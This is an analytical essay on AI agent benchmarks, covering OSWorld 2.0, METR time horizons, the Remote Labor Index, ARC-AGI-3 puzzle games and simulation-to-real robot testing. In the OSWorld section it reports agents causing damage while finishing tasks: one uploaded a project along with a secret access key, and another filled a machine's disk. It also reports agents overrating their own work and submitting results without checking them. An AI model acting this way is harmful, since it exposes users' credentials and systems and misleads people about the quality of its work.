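Results for tasks of different lengths provide a better test of the curve. On tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24%. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model in the analysis exceeded 10%, and none completed any task longer than 163 minutes. Leading agents scored 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld, from which the same calculation predicts 27% to 32% for a 30-minute task and 7% to 9% for a three-hour task. The actual results were lower for both short and long tasks. The zero on the longest tasks could be due to chance,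 because an agent with a 7% chance per task would fail fifteen tasks in a row about a third of the time. Even so, success clearly fell with length, which is consistent with the curve.

### Why agents leave long jobs unfinished

*OSWorld 2.0* found that the agents could generally operate the programs and write code. Their main weaknesses were in keeping track of the goal and noticing mistakes. They forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted results without checking them.

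The researchers read the records of three models to find out whether particular difficulties had caused the failures. They labelled each attempt by whether the agent had handled the difficulty, been blocked by it or never faced it, because an agent that fails a task with a tutorial may have failed before reaching the tutorial. Agents did worst when they had to work out facts that nobody had stated, follow many items at once, reconcile conflicting records or keep up with changes. A task such as painting a background green involves few of these difficulties.

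Every model examined also spent less than 7% of its activity recovering from errors and repairing earlier work. Waiting alone made up 13.9% of all actions. A perfect agent would need no repairs, so the low share doesn't prove that more checking would help, but these agents left most of their tasks unfinished.

Coding skill helps a lot on the original OSWorld, but its effects here were mixed. GPT-5.5 used code, files and other programmatic routes for 78% of its activity. It did well when the information was well structured and less well when a condition appeared only on the screen. MiniMax M3 kept switching between code and clicking, and scored zero on 45% of tasks. The researchers suspect that the switching hurt performance, but they had only one run per model, and a weaker model may switch more because nothing it tries is working.

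Some agents completed the request but caused damage along the way. One uploaded a software project along with a secret access key that it should have removed. Another saw that the computer had 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, and filled the disk. Longer jobs give an agent more chances to make such mistakes, and a score based only on the requested result may not reflect them.

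### Newer models on the same jobs

These results date from June 2026, and scores rose quickly afterwards. OpenAI reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 72.9%. All three are probably partial scores. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% and a strict completion rate of 13.0%, and a jump to 65.7% is much more plausible from 49.5% than from 13.0%.

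A partial score of 72.6% could correspond to very different shares of finished tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's incomplete tasks averaged 43%, as those of Claude Opus 4.8 did, it would have finished about 52% of the tasks. If they averaged 60%, it would have finished only about 32%. Either figure would be a large improvement on 20.6% within a few months. Strict completion, which Epoch AI shows in its chart of the benchmark, is the better measure for comparing these models with the June results, provided it is used for both.

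### Longer software tasks and everyday research

The longest measured horizons are still in software. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

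METR had to add harder tasks because its older set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Measuring how long people take to complete long tasks is also expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged the older set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of improvement is therefore better established than the 27-hour figure. However, METR may have assigned stronger people to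 the harder tasks, which could bias the rate too.

The update also included work that programs can't easily score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but they have no comparable way to mark a choice of research direction.

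Records of everyday work inside AI companies give lower figures than METR's tests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), between March and October the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

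A logistic curve through the two October figures, each placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. That is about a twelfth of 27 hours, but the two numbers measure human time differently. METR's times come from people who are new to the project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an estimate that experts in the field could be up to ten times faster, so familiarity alone could account for most of the gap.

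Naam's criticism concerns tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Using the companies' data, Naam estimates the length of these tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after correcting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 to 41 times longer. The rough curve through OpenAI's October figures also gives about 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, so 2.2 hours and 16 minutes can describe the same agents at different success rates.

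Between March and October, the 50% horizon more than doubled from about 50 minutes, while the 80% horizon barely changed from about 13 minutes. The March horizons come from fitting OpenAI's figures in the same way. Each month's curve is fitted to only two data points, which makes it uncertain, particularly for tasks far shorter than two hours, but Naam also found slow growth at the 80% level. Agents seem to have become much better at long research tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

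### Tests closer to paid work

The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that professionals have completed, including product designs, floor plans, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

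The best rate was 2.5% when the benchmark came out. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise came from a better setup. Each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two. The critic made up for agents' tendency to overrate their own work, a weakness that OSWorld 2.0 had exposed.

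Across three tests, Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of short desktop tasks, 20.6% of long ones, and 8.3% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Length alone doesn't explain the last drop. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests the freelance projects, success did not fall as human working time rose, and the time-horizon model fitted the data poorly. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A time horizon measured on software tasks can't predict which of these projects an agent will complete.

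Professional quality is also harder to check than the contents of a spreadsheet. One project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. The Center for AI Safety had built an AI judge and tuned it on earlier models, but the judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human evaluators. It still ranked the models much as the human evaluators did.

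Agents' Last Exam also tests professional work, but gives agents a wider choice of tools. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that only 34% of the exam's public tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, so a high score may reflect coding and web searching more than skill with a graphical interface. Comparisons on the exam also depend on which tasks are included. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (November 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra's partial score was 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2's, at about 5% of the cost. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. If Fable's average were near 50%, including those nine tasks could move it by almost four points in either direction. Astra would probably still lead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

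Epoch AI ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard the organisation expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Of their predecessors, Journal du Net lists GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench, a test of automating business processes, but behind it on AA-Briefcase, a test of professional reasoning. Benchmarks can identify a group of leading models, but an employer choosing between the top two would learn more by testing them on its own work.

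Two Claude models matched a contractor on one of Epoch AI's tasks, analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that preference will often treat a job as finished before it meets the employer's standard.

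## Whether puzzle and game scores predict computer use

AI models are trained on manuals and forum posts about most common programs, so their scores on real software partly reflect familiarity with it. Puzzle games let researchers test models on newly invented rules. Some researchers hope the results also predict general computer use, including work in unfamiliar software. That prediction depends on skills transferring from one task to the other, because a puzzle game and an expense system have almost no content in common.

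### Earlier games and toy worlds

Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU followed typed English instructions to move simulated blocks. Many researchers expected to extend such programs step by step to the everyday world. In 2013, researchers released a collection of Atari games for evaluating general agents. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) extended this approach to "the world's supply of games, websites and other applications". Its agents saw screen pixels and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, much as computer-use agents do now.

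The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that early success is poor evidence that a project will reach its goal. He called the mistake of assuming otherwise the "first step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Climbing a hill gains height, for example, but doesn't show that more climbing will lead to the sky. Dreyfus also doubted that AI was possible at all, which recent results have made very hard to defend. But his objection about early success still holds, because an ability that produces a high score on one task may be of little use on the next.

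Developments after Universe give the objection some support. OpenAI had chosen the right interface, but the agents that later did well on OSWorld were built from language models rather than from programs that had learned games from scratch. The earlier work was still useful, since developers now also train language models by trial and error in simulated environments.

### The argument for puzzle games

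The current version of the argument is about ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. It runs as follows:

1. To succeed in a new game, a player must explore it, build a model of how it works, set a goal and plan a way there.
2. To succeed with unfamiliar software, an agent must do the same.
3. A model's score on the games therefore forecasts how well it will use computers in general.

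Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because office work may also demand abilities that the games don't, and agents may lack those abilities. The argument also assumes that planning in a game and planning in an office draw on the same ability, but using the same word for both doesn't show that they do.

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), ARC Prize predicted that agents at work would meet unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools, and that "failure will often look exactly like the failure modes in ARC-AGI-3". Its staff had reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which had both scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3.

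### The record of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of static puzzles. François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, and ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

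Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Then ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's o3, and 87.5% when the model used about 172 times as much computation. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), this jump showed that models that reason before they answer had arrived, and the same advance soon made coding agents useful. This is a success for the puzzle approach, because the score rose before coding agents became widespread.

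The record on computer use is worse. The released version of o3, which OpenAI has said differs from the preview, scored 23.0% on OSWorld without an elaborate harness. High scores also did not carry over within the ARC-AGI series. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although part of that drop came from the harness.

Models may also have had a lot of practice on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. ARC Prize concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning. The test puzzles are then not very new to the model, even if it has never seen those particular ones.

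### How an ARC-AGI-3 game works

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, and ARC Prize keeps 110 of them private. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine its rules in harder ways.

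In the public game cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover both effects, notice the target pattern at the top left, and realise that turning the container the right way before dipping it will reproduce the pattern. Eight of the eleven people who tried it finished every level. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the first key's effect by its fourth move and had seen the second's by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan and scored zero.

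The human results come from members of the public whom ARC Prize invited to a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 participants, who had one attempt at each game they tried. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games because it accepted a game only if at least two people finished it, usually out of about ten. The 100% is not a typical person's score. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

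Scoring depends on efficiency. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an agent completes the level in a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point ARC Prize stops the attempt. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last a weight of 5/15.

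Under this formula, an agent that finishes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40% (6/15). ARC Prize has a good reason to count actions, because an agent that tries everything until something works hasn't understood much. But an employer would often prefer the slower agent that finishes, so the score is an awkward basis for forecasting performance at office work.

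### Scores from March to November 2026

The best scores went from almost nothing to the maximum in eight months:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
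| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the score GPT-6 got in OpenAI's harness, so the November scores probably come from providers' harnesses too. The strongest models now score near the maximum, but the benchmark still separates the rest. For example, Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October.

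The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ because of memory. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In OpenAI's harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises the older parts of a long game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move and gradually lost the record of its earlier moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

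ARC Prize replied that a standard setup, without providers' own settings, keeps comparisons between models fair, The Decoder reported. It now publishes scores from both setups. The standard setup is better for ranking models from different companies, but the provider's setup is more relevant to forecasts about products, because companies sell agents that remember what they have done.

A harness designed around particular games is less informative. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1% on a version of a fourth game, but the model stayed at zero on a fifth. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own general-purpose harness, compared with 30.2% in the official test. The two figures may not be comparable, because outside developers can normally run only the easier public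 games. Still, the gap is another reason not to treat 30.2% as the limit of what Opus 5 could do.

### What a high score shows about the model

The first premise is well supported for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, at its highest reasoning effort and in OpenAI's harness, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Random search could not do this, because every useless move counts against the score. The model also wrote itself compact notes on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. It probably could not have played so efficiently without exploring, modelling and planning.

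It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond such games. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its score on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

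Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a single bad game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning agrees that Opus 5 improved on Witness overall. They disagree about how much of the ARC-AGI-3 gain was general, and the smaller gain on Witness suggests that a good part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain was specific to that benchmark.

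### Whether unfamiliar software is like an unfamiliar game

The second premise is weaker. An agent that opens an unfamiliar expense system has to explore it, but the buttons have labels, the user has stated the goal, and the model's training data probably covers a dozen similar systems. ARC-AGI-3 omits all of this help by design. A model can therefore do very badly at the games and still be fairly good at using software.

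GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two models behind ARC Prize's prediction in May, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the games. On the long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, they passed about half of the checks and fully completed 13.0% and 18.2% of the tasks, respectively. A forecaster relying on the game scores would have expected almost no success from either model and more completed tasks from GPT-5.5, though a gap of a quarter of a point is weak evidence about either model.

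The models' failures in the games had three common causes. They identified what an action did but not the wider rule. They treated a game as a familiar one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong approach. They also passed a level by luck and then applied a false theory to the next. Some failures on work tasks look similar. In Dong and colleagues' audit of recorded failures, agents often repeated an action that had no effect, apparently without revising their assumptions about the page.

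Other failures on OSWorld 2.0 have no counterpart in the games. Agents forgot conditions, missed emails and guessed instead of asking. The games can't test for these mistakes because they have no instructions, no incoming messages and nobody to ask. ARC Prize's prediction was partly right, but the word "exactly" made it too strong.

By September, ARC Prize itself was more cautious. It called Astra's result a step change in what the leading models can do, but repeated that a perfect score would not prove artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. It added that its games have a narrow format, fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

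### Three models on three benchmarks

Comparing models on the games and on work would test the conclusion more directly. One suitable test of work is *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026). Zapier, a company that connects business programs, built it from patterns of use on its own platform. A task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a chat service. The agent reaches them through APIs, interfaces that let one program send requests to another, so it never uses a screen. It has to find the right requests by itself, follow a company policy and ignore misleading records. A program then checks whether the correct data ended up in each system.

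Finding one's way around unfamiliar interfaces is what the second premise is about, so if the argument works anywhere, it should work here. OpenAI published these results with the release of GPT-6 Astra:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 30.2% | 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

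The three models rank in the same order on every row. This is encouraging but weak evidence that puzzle and game scores predict computer use, because two unrelated tests would rank three models the same way one time in six. The models were also released in order from lowest-scoring to highest, between 9 July and 2 September, and newer models tend to do better on most tests, which could explain the agreement.

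The sizes of the gaps don't match. From Opus 5 to Astra, the game score more than tripled, while the OSWorld 2.0 score rose by 2.4 points. Suppose that someone in August had drawn a straight line through the results of Sol and Opus 5, and then used it to predict Astra's other scores from its score on the games:

| Benchmark | Predicted from 99.9% | Predicted from 62.7% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
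| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 84% | 77% | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | 54% | 40% | 41.4% |

With the headline figure, both forecasts are about 12 points too high. With the score from the standard harness, which is closer to the conditions for the other two models, the AutomationBench forecast is nearly right and the OSWorld 2.0 forecast is about four points too high. A line can always be drawn through two points, so the better result could easily be luck. The difference still shows how much the forecasts depend on the choice of harness, which has nothing to do with office work.

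Other conditions differed as well. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the short testing window allowed only a run at high reasoning effort, which is below the model's maximum. The OSWorld 2.0 scores cover only the tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, and that training, rather than a general ability to explore, could explain the jump on AutomationBench.

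When more models are included, their order on the games no longer matches their order on other tests. ARC Prize puts Anthropic's Fable-class models at around 20% on the games, well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Sol on both AutomationBench (17.4% against 18.1%) and Agents' Last Exam (48.7% against 53.6%). On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra was only 0.3 points ahead of Sol and was behind Opus 5.

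Aggarwal and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of computer use because they ran Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same infrastructure. Gemini had scored 35.0% on ARC-AGI-3, far below Astra. The two models tied on OSWorld's short tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra's best average score was 76.9% and Gemini's was about 60%, both including credit for unfinished work. The models thus differed greatly on the games, not at all on short tasks, and moderately on long ones. One explanation is that short tasks in common programs leave an agent little to discover, whereas long tasks give it more chances to use its ability to explore and revise.

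ARC Prize observed that a leading model usually plays a game about as efficiently as people do once it understands the rules, and gets almost nowhere until then. This may help explain why game scores move so abruptly. A modest improvement in understanding could turn many failures into near-perfect results at once, while a partial score on *OSWorld 2.0* would rise more gradually. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse.

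### Evidence that scores move together

Much larger comparisons support the weaker conclusion that good scores on one kind of test tend to go with good scores on others. Zhu, for example, found a common factor among twelve digital tests. In Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, which is a surprisingly small difference.

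As in Zhu's data, part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. An employer usually chooses among models released within a few months of each other, and the rankings may agree much less for those models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for patterns behind the correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then repeats the search on the variation that remains. The first component captured about half of the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as one would expect if models differ mainly in general ability.

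OSWorld was not among the twelve benchmarks with the most weight in that component. It had a high weight in the second component, as did other tests of agents, while a video test and the hardest tier of FrontierMath had negative weights. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on the second component and GPT-5 scored lowest, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI estimated missing scores from similar cases. Still, the result suggests that skill with computers could vary somewhat independently of skill at hard problems.

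Researchers disagree about how many such factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023. One found a single general factor, and the other found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The result depends on which models and tests the researchers include.

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for a strong general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but only in the deep world would models also improve at work that no developer has trained them to do. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent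 world, and considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data to be stronger evidence.

The most accurate predictions come from a method that makes no assumption about which of these is true. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predicted scores on four agent benchmarks from simple test questions that need no agent at all. The method works in four steps:

1. Run a group of models on the agent benchmark and on a large pool of cheap questions, which here came from 19 existing tests.
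2. Select a small number of questions, favouring those on which the models' results line up with their agent scores and those that carry the most information about differences in the pool as a whole.
3. Fit a weight to each selected question, so that the weighted sum of a model's results comes as close as possible to its agent score.
4. Give the same questions to a new model and use the weighted sum as the prediction.

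Song and colleagues tested the method by leaving out each of their 14 models in turn and predicting its score from the others. With 100 questions, the predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average. The method also picked the better of two models about 85% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agent benchmarks.

This is good evidence that agents' scores depend largely on abilities that simpler tests can measure. It is less helpful for forecasting computer use from puzzle games, because three of the four target benchmarks involve software code and the fourth, GAIA, tests research with tools. None measures work through a desktop's windows and menus. The questions were also useful because the researchers had selected them for each target, whereas nobody chose the ARC-AGI-3 games to predict office work.

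### From a correlation to a success rate

Rank agreement between two tests doesn't guarantee level agreement, and the Epoch Capabilities Index makes the reason easy to see. Following the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it places models and benchmarks on one scale, and it relates them with a curve of roughly this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and s sets how steeply scores rise. Suppose that s is 1 and two models have capabilities of 5 and 6. On a benchmark of difficulty 4, they would score 73% and 88%. On one of difficulty 8, they would score 5% and 12%. The more capable model scores higher on both, and across many models the correlation between the two benchmarks would be close to perfect. But a buyer who knew only the first pair of scores could not have predicted the second.

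To calculate the second pair, the buyer would need the difficulty and steepness of the new benchmark. Epoch AI estimates these separately for each benchmark from the scores of models that have already taken it. PACE also needs other models' scores on the target benchmark, because it derives its weights from them. Both methods can estimate a model's missing score on a known test, but not its success rate at a kind of work on which nobody has tried any model.

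Benchmark scores varied widely in spring 2026. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld and 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3. In April, Shepard and Salimans reported that the best models scored below 10% on AutomationBench.

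## Whether simulated success predicts real robots

A simulated kitchen, unlike a puzzle game, is meant to copy something real. If the copy is good enough, a policy that can put a simulated mug on a simulated shelf should also be able to put a real mug on a real shelf. The simulation-to-real gap is roboticists' term for the difference between a policy's results in a simulator and its results on a physical robot.

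### Why developers test robots in simulation

Trials on a physical robot are slow and expensive. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, watch for accidents and judge the result, and the next attempt never starts from exactly the same position. A simulator can run many trials at once, repeat a scene exactly and change one thing at a time. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) provides 2,000 simulated trials for each task and more than 230,000 indoor scenes. By comparison, it took seven universities to collect the 4,284 real-robot trials in *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025).

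Simulation also makes it easy to find out what a policy depends on. When Kim and colleagues blocked the robot's wrist camera, the success rate of the policy π0.5 fell to 2%, compared with 20% when they blocked the other camera instead.

### Where simulators depart from reality

At each small time step, a physics simulator finds which objects are touching, computes the forces between them and moves everything a little. Errors can enter in several ways, and picking up an object involves nearly all of them.

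To save computation, simulators usually replace an object's real surface with a few simpler shapes. The *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), which describes a simulated benchmark built by the robot company X Square Robot, reports trying boxes, spheres and capsules first and using more complicated shapes only where an object's hollows matter to the task. A millimetre of error in the shape of a cup's handle can make a gripper knock it away instead of closing around it. Fast simulated objects can also pass through thin ones between time steps, so X2Real's simulator runs an additional check for this.

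Friction is hard to judge from a photograph, and measuring it for all 12,485 rigid tabletop objects in X2Real's collection would take a very long time. The company's software instead uses each object's appearance and type to assign it to a broad class of material, then applies typical friction values for that class. A real cup that is wet or greasy can slip out of a grip that would hold in the simulator.

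A simulator's appearance matters because most policies act on camera images. In their overview of robot testing, Yang and colleagues note that policies trained on crude simulated images do much worse on real robots, while policies trained on realistic ones sometimes need no further training. Real images also contain noise and motion blur, and depth cameras often fail on glass and shiny metal. A simulator produces clean images unless someone adds these faults.

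A real robot arm responds with a slight delay to an image that is already slightly old, and its surroundings keep changing while the policy computes the next action. When X Square Robot let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots, the model took more than 30 seconds over each decision, and the simulator paused each time. Astra's average success rate was 36% with these pauses, which would be impossible on a real robot working with moving objects.

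Developers can correct some of these errors by calibrating the simulator. X Square Robot replayed the recorded movements of a real pair of robot arms in its simulator and adjusted two control settings until the simulated arms followed the same paths to within millimetres. However, the company warns that the settings that best reproduce free movement may not be best for handling objects.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

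Testing a policy in the same simulator it was trained in can't measure the simulation-to-real gap. LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a popular benchmark of this kind, with 130 tasks in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Developers usually fine-tune a policy for it by training a general model further on examples of the particular tasks. They often then test the policy in scenes that *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes as nearly identical to the training scenes.

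Scores soon approached 100%. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Moo Jin Kim, Chelsea Finn and Percy Liang raised the average success rate of a policy called OpenVLA from 76.5% to 97.1% by changing how they fine-tuned it.

Two altered versions of the benchmark showed how narrow this kind of success was. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions, including the camera angle, the robot's starting posture, the layout of the objects and the lighting. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%, and policies were especially sensitive to the camera angle and the starting posture. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but only because the policies tended to ignore them altogether. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings. Policies that had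 scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to 0%. They kept making the same grasping movements even when the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object.

These policies had apparently memorised movements for particular scenes. X Square Robot found a similar weakness in a policy it had trained on simulated examples of a mobile robot fetching objects. In the green-screen booth where the examples took place, the policy succeeded in 58% of trials. When the company changed only the background and the look of the table, the policy succeeded in 6 of 120 trials (5%), even though it had more time.

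A high score on LIBERO is still evidence that a method can learn from demonstrations, which helps researchers compare learning methods. But it is very weak evidence that the method would work on a robot in someone's kitchen, where the camera and the objects will never be in quite the same places as in training.

### How researchers measure agreement

Other benchmarks use policies trained on data from real robots, and use the simulator only for testing. The policies therefore cannot memorise the simulated scenes, and researchers can check the simulated scores by running the same policies on physical robots. Researchers usually report one or more of three statistics.

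Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. Any rising line will do, so if a simulator halved every success rate, r would still be 1. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) compares only the order of the scores. The third statistic, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), also takes into account how much a wrong order matters:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wᵢⱼ)

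Here N is the number of policies, R is a policy's real success rate, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator reverses the order of policies i and j and 0 if it doesn't. The size of a reversal is the gap between the two policies' real success rates. The MMRV is the average of each policy's largest reversal, so zero is a perfect score. Suppose a simulator is tested on two policies with real success rates of 40% and 35%, and it reverses their order. The largest reversal is 0.05 for both, so the MMRV is 0.05. If the real rates were 80% and 20%, the MMRV would be 0.6.

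All three statistics can be perfect even when the simulated success rates are badly wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore also propose comparing the success rates directly and estimating the probability that a policy's real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, given its simulated score. A buyer would find that probability more useful than a correlation, but calculating it requires a record of how closely simulated scores have matched real ones.

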